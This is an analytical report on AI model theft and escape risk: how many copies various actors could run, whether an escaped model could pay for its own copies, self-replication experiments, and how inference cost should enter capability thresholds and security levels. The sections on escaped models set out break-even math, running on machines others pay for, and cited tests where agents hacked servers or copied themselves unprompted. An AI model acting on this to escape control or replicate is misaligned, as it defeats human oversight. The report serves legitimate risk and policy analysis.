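Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably over a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI's total is smaller than China's, but most of it was already in Blackwell chips. If Blackwell chips made up between half and all of OpenAI's total and performed like B300s, a developer of its size could run 17 to 33 million copies. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold again in 2026, so the number of copies may now be several times higher.

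OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or about $1.3 billion a month, and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, or about $4.2 billion a month. Even companies spending at this scale have trouble getting extra chips quickly. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year, possibly well above the usual price, for a data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips and part of a second one.

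### How the AI 2027 forecast has held up

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast that the world would have 18 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of that year. Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million. AI 2027 forecast another 25 million for 2026, which now looks a little low because Nvidia's expected 23 million and the 3 million that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped in the second and third quarters already add up to 26 million.

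The forecast was also fairly accurate for individual actors. It projected that the leading company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year from about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024. That gives roughly 1.6 million a year later, close to the estimate for OpenAI. It also projected that China would keep about 12% of the world's total, and ChinaTalk's figure is 14%. However, it predicted that China would unify its computing power in a single national project by the end of 2027. So far, several companies appear to control the large Chinese sites, so to run a stolen model on all of them, the government would have to take over the sites or persuade their owners.

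If the rest of the forecast is right, China will have about 12 million H100e at the end of 2027, and the leading company will have 15 to 20 million. The forecast's record so far makes this plausible, but the years it got right were easier to predict because companies had already ordered many of the chips.

### Copies by actor

The table assumes that every chip runs the stolen model all the time, except in the first row. The figures for all of China and for a rival developer are for about the end of 2025.

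| Actor | H100-equivalents | Cost per month | Copies at about 30 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20, for 35–88 hours a month | $3,000 | 384 while the server runs |
| Criminal group | 60–160 | $200,000 | 1,200–3,000 |
| Company | 1,600–4,000 | $5 million | 30,000–77,000 |
| Mid-sized state | 19,000–22,000 | $27 million | 27,000–410,000 |
| China, Horinger only | 81,000 | $107 million | 110,000 |
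| China, all chips | 2.8 million | $1–4 billion | 4–22 million |
| Rival developer | 1.7 million | $1.3–4.2 billion | 17–33 million |

The lower figure for all of China comes from treating every chip like an H200, and the upper one comes from treating the chips rented abroad like B300s. China's monthly cost is a rough guess based on spreading $25,000 to $79,000 per H100e over five years. The $25,000 is AI 2027's forecast for 2025, and the $79,000 is the cost at Horinger.

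A larger model would reduce all the copy counts. If a B300 server can run about 30 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, as assumed earlier, each count would fall by a factor of about 13, leaving the criminal group with roughly 90 to 240 copies.

### Why a state gains only the difference

China's AI chips already train models, serve customers and run experiments, and CFR expects the country's shortage to get worse as demand grows. To run a stolen model, the government would have to stop some of this work or outbid the companies that want the chips. If it moves x chips, then

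gain = x × (s × v − o × u)

where s is the number of copies of the stolen model that each chip can run and v is the useful work each copy does. For the state's own model, the same quantities are o and u.

If Horinger were running 110,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the government replaced them with a stolen model the size of Kimi K3, the site could run only about 8,500 copies. Each would have to do 13 times as much useful work as a DeepSeek copy to match the previous total. That seems unlikely for routine programming or translation, and the state would do better to keep its own model for those tasks.

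The result is different for work that the state's own model can't do at all, because u is then zero. If only the stolen model can develop a certain kind of exploit, every success is a gain, though the state still loses the other work the chips would have done. A sensible government would therefore first use the stolen model for the few tasks where it has the largest advantage, and keep most of its chips on their existing work. One percent of China's chips could run 40,000 to 220,000 copies of a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, plenty for most such tasks.

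If the state's best model is as large as the stolen one, s and o are about equal, and the gain depends only on how much better the stolen model is. China already has Kimi K3, so it might gain only the months of lead the stolen model has. A state with many chips and no strong model would gain more from a theft, except that it can also download Kimi K3 for free.

A rival developer faces the same choice, and its chips are probably worth even more in their current use. Any chip it moves to the stolen model can no longer serve paying customers or train its next model.

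### One thief or everyone

After a public leak, the number of copies depends on everyone's chips instead of one actor's:

chips running the leaked model = chips in the world × share whose users choose to run it

Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were in operation at the end of 2025 and that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of them. If users devoted 1% of 16 million H100e to a leaked model, they would have 160,000 H100e, the same computing power as a thousand criminal groups with 64 B300s each. That could run between 220,000 and 3 million copies of a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, depending on the type of chip.

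The share of the world's AI computing power that would run a leaked model is much harder to estimate than the total stock. Most companies would probably avoid a leaked model for legal reasons, especially if a free model were nearly as good. Large owners of chips could also keep the share down by refusing to host the model. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But even 0.01% of 16 million H100e would be 1,600, ten times what the criminal group could rent at the lower price.

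The copies of a leaked model would also belong to many different people, most of whom would run small numbers for unrelated purposes. A state that keeps a stolen model secret, by contrast, can put 100,000 copies to work on one project. A leak is therefore less suited to harms that need many copies working together. The world's stock of chips hardly matters for harms that need only one good copy.

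## Could an escaped model pay for its own copies?

A thief brings a budget, but an escaped model starts with no money and no chips. If it rents chips like any other customer, its copies have to earn more than they cost to run. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for an agent that funds itself as

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud services + transaction fees + failed attempts

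Failed attempts at paid work can be an escaped model's largest expense. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, on which leading agents completed about 2.5% of freelance projects. If each attempt took an hour on an H100 rented at $2.74, every payment would have to cover 40 attempts, or about $110 in rent. Newer models probably succeed more often.

### Break-even and growth

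Let r be the income per copy per day and c the running cost per copy per day. A copy supports itself if r is greater than c. If starting another copy costs K, and all profit goes into new copies, then the number of copies grows each day by the fraction

g = (r − c) ÷ K − d

where d is the fraction of copies that stop running each day for any reason. After t days,

copies = starting number × (1 + g)^t

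A model with 27 billion parameters, for example, fits on one H100. EconoTimes gives a price of $2.74 an hour for actual rentals, which makes c about $66 a day. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a similar price, $2.82 an hour. If a new copy needs 30 days' rent in advance, K is about $1,970. We also assume that no copies stop running.

The lowest of the three incomes below comes from a real case. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. The other two incomes are invented.

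| Income per copy per day | Profit per copy per day | Time for the number of copies to double | Ten copies become, after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $29 | −$37 | never | 0, unless someone adds money |
| $80 | $14 | 96 days | 36 |
| $200 | $134 | 10.5 days | 1.4 million |

Growth could easily fail if each copy earns $80 a day. At the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, rent comes to $85 a day and each copy loses $5. Even at the lower price, the number of copies would shrink if 1% of them stopped running each day. If each copy earned $200 a day, the number would keep growing with up to 6.8% of copies stopping each day. If the advance payment covered one week instead of 30 days, profit would pay for new copies about four times as fast.

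The table assumes that each chip runs only one copy. Batching lets a chip run extra copies at almost no added cost, so three copies earning $29 each could together pay for one H100. They would need three times as much paid work as a single copy, and that work may be harder to find than the chip.

Cheaper hardware would help, but chip rents don't fall steadily. According to SemiAnalysis' price history, the rent for an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then barely changed through March 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that businesses have been paying less per token this year while B200 rents have risen. An escaped model selling ordinary AI work would therefore probably have faced lower income and higher costs.

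### When more copies mean less income for each

The growth in the $200 case can't last. At that rate, ten copies would grow to need 16 million H100s after about seven months, which equals the computing power of all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Income per copy would fall long before then, as the copies ran out of well-paid work.

Suppose that each doubling of the number of copies reduces the income of every copy by a fraction x. If the first copy earns r₁, growth stops after

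doublings = ln(r₁ ÷ c) ÷ −ln(1 − x)

Starting from one copy, with c still at $66 a day, the largest number that can cover its costs is:

| Fall in income per doubling | First copy earns $80 a day | First copy earns $200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 3.4 million |
| 10% | 3 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 1 | 31 |

How quickly income falls therefore matters far more than the exact rent. Income could fall very quickly for work with a limited number of targets, such as searching for flaws in smart contracts.

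Ordinary paid work is a much larger market, but an escaped model would have to compete with legitimate ones. A copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about $66 a month to run on full servers. A customer who knows they are hiring an AI has little reason to pay an escaped model $66 a day for similar work. An escaped model seems most likely to earn a high income through crime, or if it can do something no public model can. A model with such a lead is probably large, which makes its first copy expensive.

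### When the first copy needs a whole server

If a server costs F dollars a day and n copies on it have paid work, the condition becomes

n × r > F

The table gives the smallest n for four cases. Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, takes up about 530 GB at 4.25 bits per weight, so it fits on eight H100s. Kimi K3 needs eight B300s. Its two rows use hourly prices of $4.25, from the earlier examples, and $10.85, which EconoTimes reported in late November.

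| Model and hardware | Rent per day | Copies needed at $29 each | At $80 each | At $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, one H100 | $66 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6, eight H100s | $526 | 19 | 7 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, eight B300s at the lower price | $816 | 29 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi K3, eight B300s at the higher price | $2,083 | 72 | 27 | 11 |

If a B300 server can run about 30 copies of Kimi K3 at a useful speed, as assumed earlier, the case that needs 72 copies is impossible.

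Having to rent a whole server is mainly an obstacle at the start. An escaped model the size of Kimi K3 would need $24,500 to $62,500 to cover rent for the first 30 days, and then enough work to keep several copies busy. But 30 copies each earning $200 a day would bring in $6,000 a day. After rent, they could pay for 30 days on a second server within 5 to 16 days.

### Experiments on self-replication

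Several groups have tested whether agents can set up working copies of themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025) tested 32 models with 1.7 billion to 123 billion parameters. The researchers told each agent to copy itself into a container, an isolated environment on the same physical machine. The agent had access to its own weights and code, a login for requesting the container, and one chip with 80 GB of memory to run the copy. Some of the necessary software was missing, and the agent had to identify and install it.

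Each of the 32 models had ten attempts, and 11 models succeeded at least once. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 123 billion each succeeded seven times. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters, and Pan and colleagues report success rates of both 10% and 30% at that size.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) examined whether agents would replicate without an instruction to do so. Each agent ran a service on a computing cluster and had to relieve an overload, which it could do by starting more copies of itself. The researchers supplied the cluster, instructions for managing it and, for open models, four 80 GB chips per instance. The larger models in a family usually replicated more often over ten trials:

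| Model family | Parameters | Trials in which the agent started a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 80% |

Size alone did not determine whether a model started a copy, since Llama 3.3, which also has 70 billion parameters, never did. Claude and GPT models often started "copies", but these only sent requests to the developers' servers, so the models did not copy their weights.

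The updated edition of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used the same supplied cluster but had an automated process repeatedly reduce the number of running instances. Most of the 21 model versions completed the first steps, but few completed the whole task. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

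In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents had to hack into the second machine themselves. The targets were test servers, each with one easily exploited flaw and no further defenses. The researchers supplied the machines, the agent software and a prompt that told the agent to copy itself. All the chips had 80 GB of memory, and the results exclude runs in which the model refused.

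| Model | Parameters | Chips | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion | two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 35 billion | one A100 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6 | 35 billion | one A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | one A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. However, both models installed the weights of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model because they had no access to their own. Their results therefore measure skill at the task and don't show that an agent could find hardware for a model of their size.

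Air and colleagues also ran a chain of copies across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a single 80 GB chip. Starting from one prompt, the 27-billion-parameter model produced three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Renting four chips for that long would cost about $30 at H100 prices. Copying a small model costs little compared with running the copies for months.

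None of these four tests required the agent to earn money or pay for hardware. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), simulated agents needed energy to keep operating and could produce and trade resources, but the energy was not real money. The smart contract search counted both income and inference cost, but the thefts were simulated and the researchers paid for the inference. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the field lacked comprehensive benchmarks that measure both revenue and operating cost.

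The break-even condition also assumes that the model pays for the machines it runs on. In Air and colleagues' test, the agents ran copies on machines that someone else paid for. If an escaped model could do this outside a laboratory, c would be close to zero, and growth would instead be limited by the number of suitable machines. A machine with one 80 GB chip would be much easier to find than a server with more than 1.6 TB of chip memory.

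### Spreading one model over distant machines

A thief with a data center can run a larger model mostly by using more of the same chips, which are already linked by fast connections. An escaped model may only have access to separate machines in different places. If its weights don't fit on one machine, data has to cross the internet several times for every token it generates.

The simplest way to split a model is to give each machine a group of consecutive layers. The machines then process each token in order, and the last one sends the result back to the first so that the next token can begin. Ignoring the time for the calculation itself,

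tokens per second per copy ≤ 1 ÷ (number of machines × delay between machines)

The table applies the formula to Kimi K3, assuming a delay of 30 milliseconds between machines. The last row instead splits the experts in each layer across different machines, so each token has to make a round trip between machines at all 92 layers.

| Where the weights are | Internet delays per token | Upper limit for one copy |
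|---|---|---|
| Two B200 servers, split by layers | 2 | 17 tokens a second |
| Three H100 servers, split by layers | 3 | 11 tokens a second |
| 50 home graphics cards, split by layers | 50 | 0.7 tokens a second |
| Home graphics cards, experts spread out | 184 | 0.2 tokens a second |

Two or three distant servers could therefore run slow but usable copies. With the model split by layers across 50 home graphics cards, a 100,000-token job would take about 42 hours, which speculative decoding might cut to about 14. Home computers also go offline. If each of the 50 were online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 would be online at once only about 60% of the time.

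The delay limits the speed of each copy more than the total output, because the machines can work on other copies' tokens while one token is in transit. Total output depends more on the capacity of the connections. Suppose the machines pass on 8,000 two-byte numbers (16 kilobytes) for each token. A connection of one gigabit per second could then carry about 7,800 tokens a second, and a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second could carry about 160.

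That capacity has to cover input as well as output. For a typical coding request of 142,000 input tokens, sending the intermediate results would take 18 seconds on the faster connection and 15 minutes on the home one. If the machines kept their caches, they would need to send results only for the new input in later requests.

These calculations use assumed delays and connection speeds, so real systems could differ a good deal. But splitting the model doesn't seem to save money either. At the $9.52 an hour that EconoTimes reports for the B200, two servers with eight B200s each cost about $3,660 a day, compared with $2,083 for one B300 server that holds the whole model. A larger model would have to be split across servers. With 10 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits each, the weights would take up 5.3 TB and need at least three B300 servers.

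Larger models also take longer to copy. The 27-billion-parameter model is about 56 GB at 16 bits per weight, which a gigabit connection can transfer in under eight minutes. NVIDIA's 1.6 TB version of Kimi K3 would take about three and a half hours.

### A smaller model that is able enough

Small models avoid most of these problems, and they are getting better at copying themselves. In Air and colleagues' test, the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded 33% of the time, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The success rate of Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model rose from zero to 13% between one version and the next. These are small samples from an easy test, but it seems unwise to assume that only models with trillions of parameters will be able to copy themselves.

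Earning more than the rent is harder, because it depends on what other models can do. Suppose a frontier model could earn $200 a day at some task now, and a small public model could do the same task a year later, in line with the gap on general tests. By then, many legitimate users could run the small model too, and competition would push the price of the work down toward the cost of the chips. An escaped copy might still profit from crime, where legitimate users wouldn't compete with it, although criminals could run the same model.

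## How should inference cost enter capability thresholds?

Developers and governments use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A threshold usually describes what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, but that depends partly on how much the user spends running the model. A model that fails a task at $10 an attempt might succeed at $1,000. A test capped at $10 an attempt would miss the ability, while a test with no spending limit might count an ability that few thieves could afford to use.

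### Cost in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

Only one of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the cost of running a model. It covers automated research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". Anthropic would also consider it met if AI progress had doubled in pace, or if the company expected it to, with automated research as a plausible cause.

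The cost condition would rarely change whether a model meets the threshold. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year (an invented figure). If "within a factor of 5" means up to five times as expensive, the models that replace this person could cost up to $5 million a year. The earlier estimate for matching a worker on suitable jobs was $20 to $200 a month in chip rent, or at most $2,400 a year. To fail the condition, research would have to take about 2,000 times as much inference as those jobs, or 160 times as much with a model the size of Kimi K3.

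The condition about pace doesn't mention cost, but it depends on how many copies Anthropic can run. A thief with 64 rented chips has about 1/17,000 of Anthropic's computing budget, so they could not speed up research in the same way with the same weights. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided in November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The cost condition apparently played no part in the decision.

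Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons includes a budget for the attacker, because it concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model, such as a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. One million dollars would rent a server of eight B300s for more than three years, so inference cost would hardly limit such a team. The remaining thresholds, for known chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, do not specify any cost.

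OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. None of these thresholds includes the cost of running the model. OpenAI does consider cost earlier, when it decides which risks to track. A risk qualifies only if existing tools could not produce the same outcome, including "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A familiar harm can therefore count as a new risk if AI makes it much cheaper to cause.

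Some of OpenAI's thresholds do involve scale or speed. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to scaling up attacks, which depends partly on what each attack costs. The smart contract search, for example, barely covered its inference cost. A model reaches the High level in self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, which implies running at least one copy per researcher. One sign of the Critical level is that, for several months in a row, a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as in 2024.

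OpenAI may soon change these definitions. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 definition, a model that can do this qualifies as Critical whether each exploit costs $100 or $1 million. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the High and Critical levels in November.

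Leaving cost out of capability thresholds also affects when developers retest a model. If a model is below the High level, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a quantized or distilled version, unless there is reason to think its abilities have increased significantly. This is sensible for harms that need only one good copy. But if the new version costs a tenth as much to run, a fraudster can approach ten times as many people for the same money, with no gain in the model's capability.

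### Why limits on training compute miss some abilities

Some laws use training compute as a rough proxy for how dangerous a model might be. Ord puts the thresholds at 10²⁵ operations for the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ for a US executive order that is no longer in force. At the lower B300 rental price, with chips running at 40% of peak speed, training runs of these sizes would cost about $13 million and $131 million.

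OpenAI handles such legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which, unlike its Preparedness Framework, relies on legal compute thresholds. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so a way of handling cost that developers adopt now could later become a legal requirement.

A training threshold misses abilities that users buy with computing at the time of use. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times the normal amount of inference. By his rule of thumb for converting inference into pretraining, its effective level is

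24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

or roughly that of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. The model would be well below the EU's limit on paper and well above it in ability.

The same rule gives how much inference a model needs to reach a particular threshold. The 10²⁴ model would need about 27 times the normal inference to perform like a model at 10²⁵, and about 720 times to perform like one at 10²⁶. A task that normally costs $1 would cost $27 or $720, which an attacker could easily pay for a few important tasks but perhaps not for a million. Given the uncertainty in the rule, the 720 could be anything from 100 to 10,000.

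Extra inference doesn't always help this much, but Ord noted that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. He thought OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on o3, might already outperform a system pretrained with 10²⁶ operations while technically staying below that threshold.

Thresholds could count training and inference together, but Ord objects that the current approach aims to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", whereas a combined threshold would depend on how someone uses the model. The same weights could be below the threshold when used to answer a student's question and above it when used to work on one problem for a week. The objection is even stronger if the model is stolen, because the thief decides how much inference to use and the developer's limits no longer apply.

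As a possible compromise, Ord suggests that the rules could cover every model above 10²⁶ operations, plus any model above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, whose training enables it to benefit from a lot of inference. This depends only on the model, but Ord thinks it would still be more complicated and less clear-cut. It would also cover many more developers, because training models to reason at length is now common, so the lower threshold would often apply, and renting the chips for 10²⁴ operations costs only about $1.3 million.

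### Measuring ability against spending

Capability tests avoid this problem by measuring what a model does, but someone has to decide how much inference to allow. OpenAI tests models at their highest-capability settings, with the best available supporting software, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify an inference budget in dollars or tokens.

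Anthropic's early policy had a more definite rule, which called for spending 1% of compute, presumably training compute, on getting the best performance out of a model in tests. That would have been about $780,000 for GPT-4 and around $8 million for the most expensive runs of mid-2026, so the budget would have grown tenfold even if attackers had no more money than before. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the rule with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some earlier tests had not used basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low.

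Developers could report cost in several ways, and these can rank the same models differently. The table shows two invented models on a test of dangerous tasks:

| Budget per task | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | 20% |
| $100 | 45% | 45% |
| $1,000 | 46% | 70% |

The simplest approach is to test at a stated budget, but the result depends on the budget chosen. Model A might look twice as dangerous as model B at $10 per task but much safer at $1,000. A single score also doesn't show whether a model has reached its limit or would keep improving with more money. In the AI Security Institute's tests, for example, models solved some tasks with 50 million tokens that they did not solve with 10 million. Even if every token were charged at Kimi K3's price for output tokens, 50 million would cost $750 per attempt. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore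 have missed abilities that one person could afford to use.

Publishing the whole curve of score against spending would show that model A levels off at about 46% and that model B gains 25 percentage points for every tenfold increase in budget. But the curve doesn't by itself determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and extending it beyond the tested range is risky. Model B's line would reach 95% at $10,000 and 120% at $100,000, which is impossible, so its gains must slow at some point. The curve also depends on how it is measured. An agent that knows it has $1,000 may plan its work differently from one that expects to stop at $10, so its score after spending the first $10 can understate what it would achieve if it had planned for a $10 budget.

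A developer could instead report the cost of reaching a fixed score. Model B reaches 60% at about $400 per task, while model A seems unlikely to reach it at any price. This cost is easy to compare with an attacker's budget, but it doesn't show what higher or lower scores would cost. Two models might both reach 60% at $400 per task, but one might then level off while the other reaches 90% at $500.

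When an attacker needs one success and can recognize it, a useful version is

cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

For the smart contract agents, this was $1,738 per flaw. Like the earlier formula for repeated attempts, it assumes that attempts are independent.

Anthropic's factor of 5 compares the cost of the model with the cost of people doing the same work. This comparison suits a company deciding whether to replace its staff, but it suits crime less well, because experts are hard to hire for illegal work at any salary. Another measure is the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a person given the same money. Once the model is better at every budget, this measure has no finite value.

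All these measures also depend on whose costs the developer uses. By the earlier estimate for the AES attack, a thief might pay about a ninth of Anthropic's prices. Developers' own costs can also include safeguards that a thief would leave out. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks every token, adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. Leaving it out would lower a thief's cost by about a sixth.

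### How long cost protects

Suppose a task costs M times what an actor can spend, and the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the cost is M ÷ gᵗ times the actor's budget. The task becomes affordable when this reaches 1, so

years of protection = ln M ÷ ln g

| M | g = 1.5 | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 years | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
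| 1,000 | 17.0 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The columns up to 3 apply to someone who keeps running the same weights, and the last two apply to someone who can switch to any newer model of equal ability. The choice of column matters more than a moderate error in M. At M = 100, a thief limited to the stolen weights waits about five years, while someone who can use the cheapest equivalent model waits about two.

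M also depends on the actor. A $2 million task costs about 670 times the monthly budget of the person with $3,000, ten times that of the criminal group with $200,000, and less than half that of the company with $5 million. With the same weights and g = 2.5, the person would wait about seven years and the criminal group two and a half, while the company could start immediately. These delays are upper estimates, because the person and the group could save up for longer than a month. A developer who claims that cost protects a model therefore needs to specify which actors it protects against.

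Using both rates shows whether a thief would benefit from waiting. Suppose public models follow the fast trend one year behind, so that a public model can do the task within the actor's budget after

1 + ln M ÷ ln 10 years

For M = 100, this is three years, which is two years before the thief could afford to do the task with the stolen weights. The break-even point is about M = 4.6. If the task costs more than that, the thief will be able to do it with a public model before they can afford to do it with the stolen one, so stealing the weights gives this thief no advantage.

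The result depends heavily on the one-year lag, which comes from general benchmarks. A dangerous ability could take longer to appear in public models, especially if developers tried to keep it out of them. With a three-year lag, the break-even point rises to about M = 96, and many more thieves would benefit from stealing the weights. If a public model gains the ability first, the harm becomes affordable without the stolen weights, so protecting those particular weights loses its value.

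By the same formula, Anthropic's factor of 5 works as an early warning. If the cost of automated research falls tenfold a year, a model that costs five times as much as the staff it replaces will cost the same as them after about eight months. If the cost falls 2.5-fold a year, this will take 21 months.

### The case for leaving cost out

A capability threshold that leaves out inference cost is simpler, and developers have strong reasons to argue that their models are below the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Constantin, the possibility that Astra had reached that level was one reason OpenAI rewrote its rules, and the company had also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. A developer might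 therefore be tempted to choose a high estimate of an attack's cost, which outsiders would have trouble checking without knowing the model's size and how efficiently it runs.

Overstating the cost tenfold would make protection appear to last one year longer at g = 10 and two and a half years longer at g = 2.5. A new model usually stays at the frontier for less than two and a half years. A developer could honestly make a similar mistake by using its own prices. If a thief pays a ninth of those prices, protection at g = 2.5 ends 2.4 years earlier than the developer expects.

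Developers already find it hard to judge what a model can do, and a threshold that included inference cost would require them to estimate that too. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and its chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, in April and July, and describes it as difficult to put into practice.

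These are good reasons not to exempt a model from a threshold because its inference cost is high. But cost still affects the test result even if the written definition leaves it out. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, three attempts will almost certainly fail, while 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Whether the model "can" do the task therefore depends on how many attempts the tester pays for. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold could test on a small budget, and a reader who doesn't know the budget couldn't tell.

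A reasonable compromise is to define most thresholds by ability alone and require developers to publish the budget they tested with. The budget should be based on what a named type of attacker could spend, with an allowance for falling costs:

test budget = attacker's budget × gᵗ

where t is how long the result needs to remain valid and g is the rate for fixed weights, since the test covers one particular model. For the criminal group's $200,000 and a period of two years, this gives $1.25 million. A developer could spend that on a single decisive task but hardly on each of a hundred. For the rest, it could test at several smaller budgets and publish the curve, and treat the model as having crossed the threshold if the score is still rising steeply at the highest one.

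Inference cost should play no further part in the threshold for a model that might advise someone on a biological attack, because a few thousand dollars already buys more advice than a person can read. The case for including cost is stronger when the harm requires many copies of the model, as with automated research or large-scale fraud. A fraud threshold, for instance, could be the cost per victim below which a large campaign becomes profitable.

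Such a threshold would need regular checks even if the weights never changed. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and could include an updated cost in each one. If the cost of running the same weights falls 2.5-fold a year, it falls by a factor of about 1.6 in six months. A model whose cost was well above the limit in one report would therefore be unlikely to fall below it before the next.

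## How should inference cost enter the choice of security level?

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to decide which thieves its security must stop. High inference cost rarely justifies a lower security level, even though a thief who can't afford to run a model can't do much harm with it. The thieves who can defeat strong security can usually also afford to run what they steal.

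### How RAND and others match levels to models

RAND's five security levels rank attackers but do not specify which level a model needs. In 2024, RAND suggested only that developers might choose measures according to each model's assessed risk. It treated the cost of running a stolen model as a low barrier, which is right for an attacker who wants a few answers but not for one who wants to run thousands of copies.

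RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights also leaves developers to decide, through their own cost-benefit analyses, which secrets justify the expense of protection. It estimates what security would protect a given secret from a given attacker. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, takes a stronger position than RAND's own conclusion, describing SL4 and SL5 as recommended for models with dangerous capabilities.

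Other proposals link SL5, the top security level, to automated AI research. A commenter on *The Checklist*, a forum post about what AI safety will require, argued that AI systems that speed up AI research more than fivefold need at least SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) names a developer close to fully automating AI research as a primary user of SL5, and lets each developer decide which of its models need it. Both proposals depend on a model's capabilities rather than what a thief would pay to run it.

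Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, developers should take precautions against opportunistic theft. If it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, or could automate research, they should have security roughly in line with SL4, adjusted to the strongest plausible attackers. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if its competitors don't.

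Under the policy, a developer would have to argue that theft would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The developer might cite inference cost, claiming that no plausible thief could afford to run enough copies.

### What developers say they have

Google DeepMind comes closest to using RAND's scale. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a minimum security level for each of its capability thresholds, with particularly high levels for models that could automate machine-learning research. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, the company said in August 2025 that it had implemented SL2. In April 2026 it published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026). According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the standard for misuse risks is now "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against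 insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. That covers much of what RAND puts in SL3.

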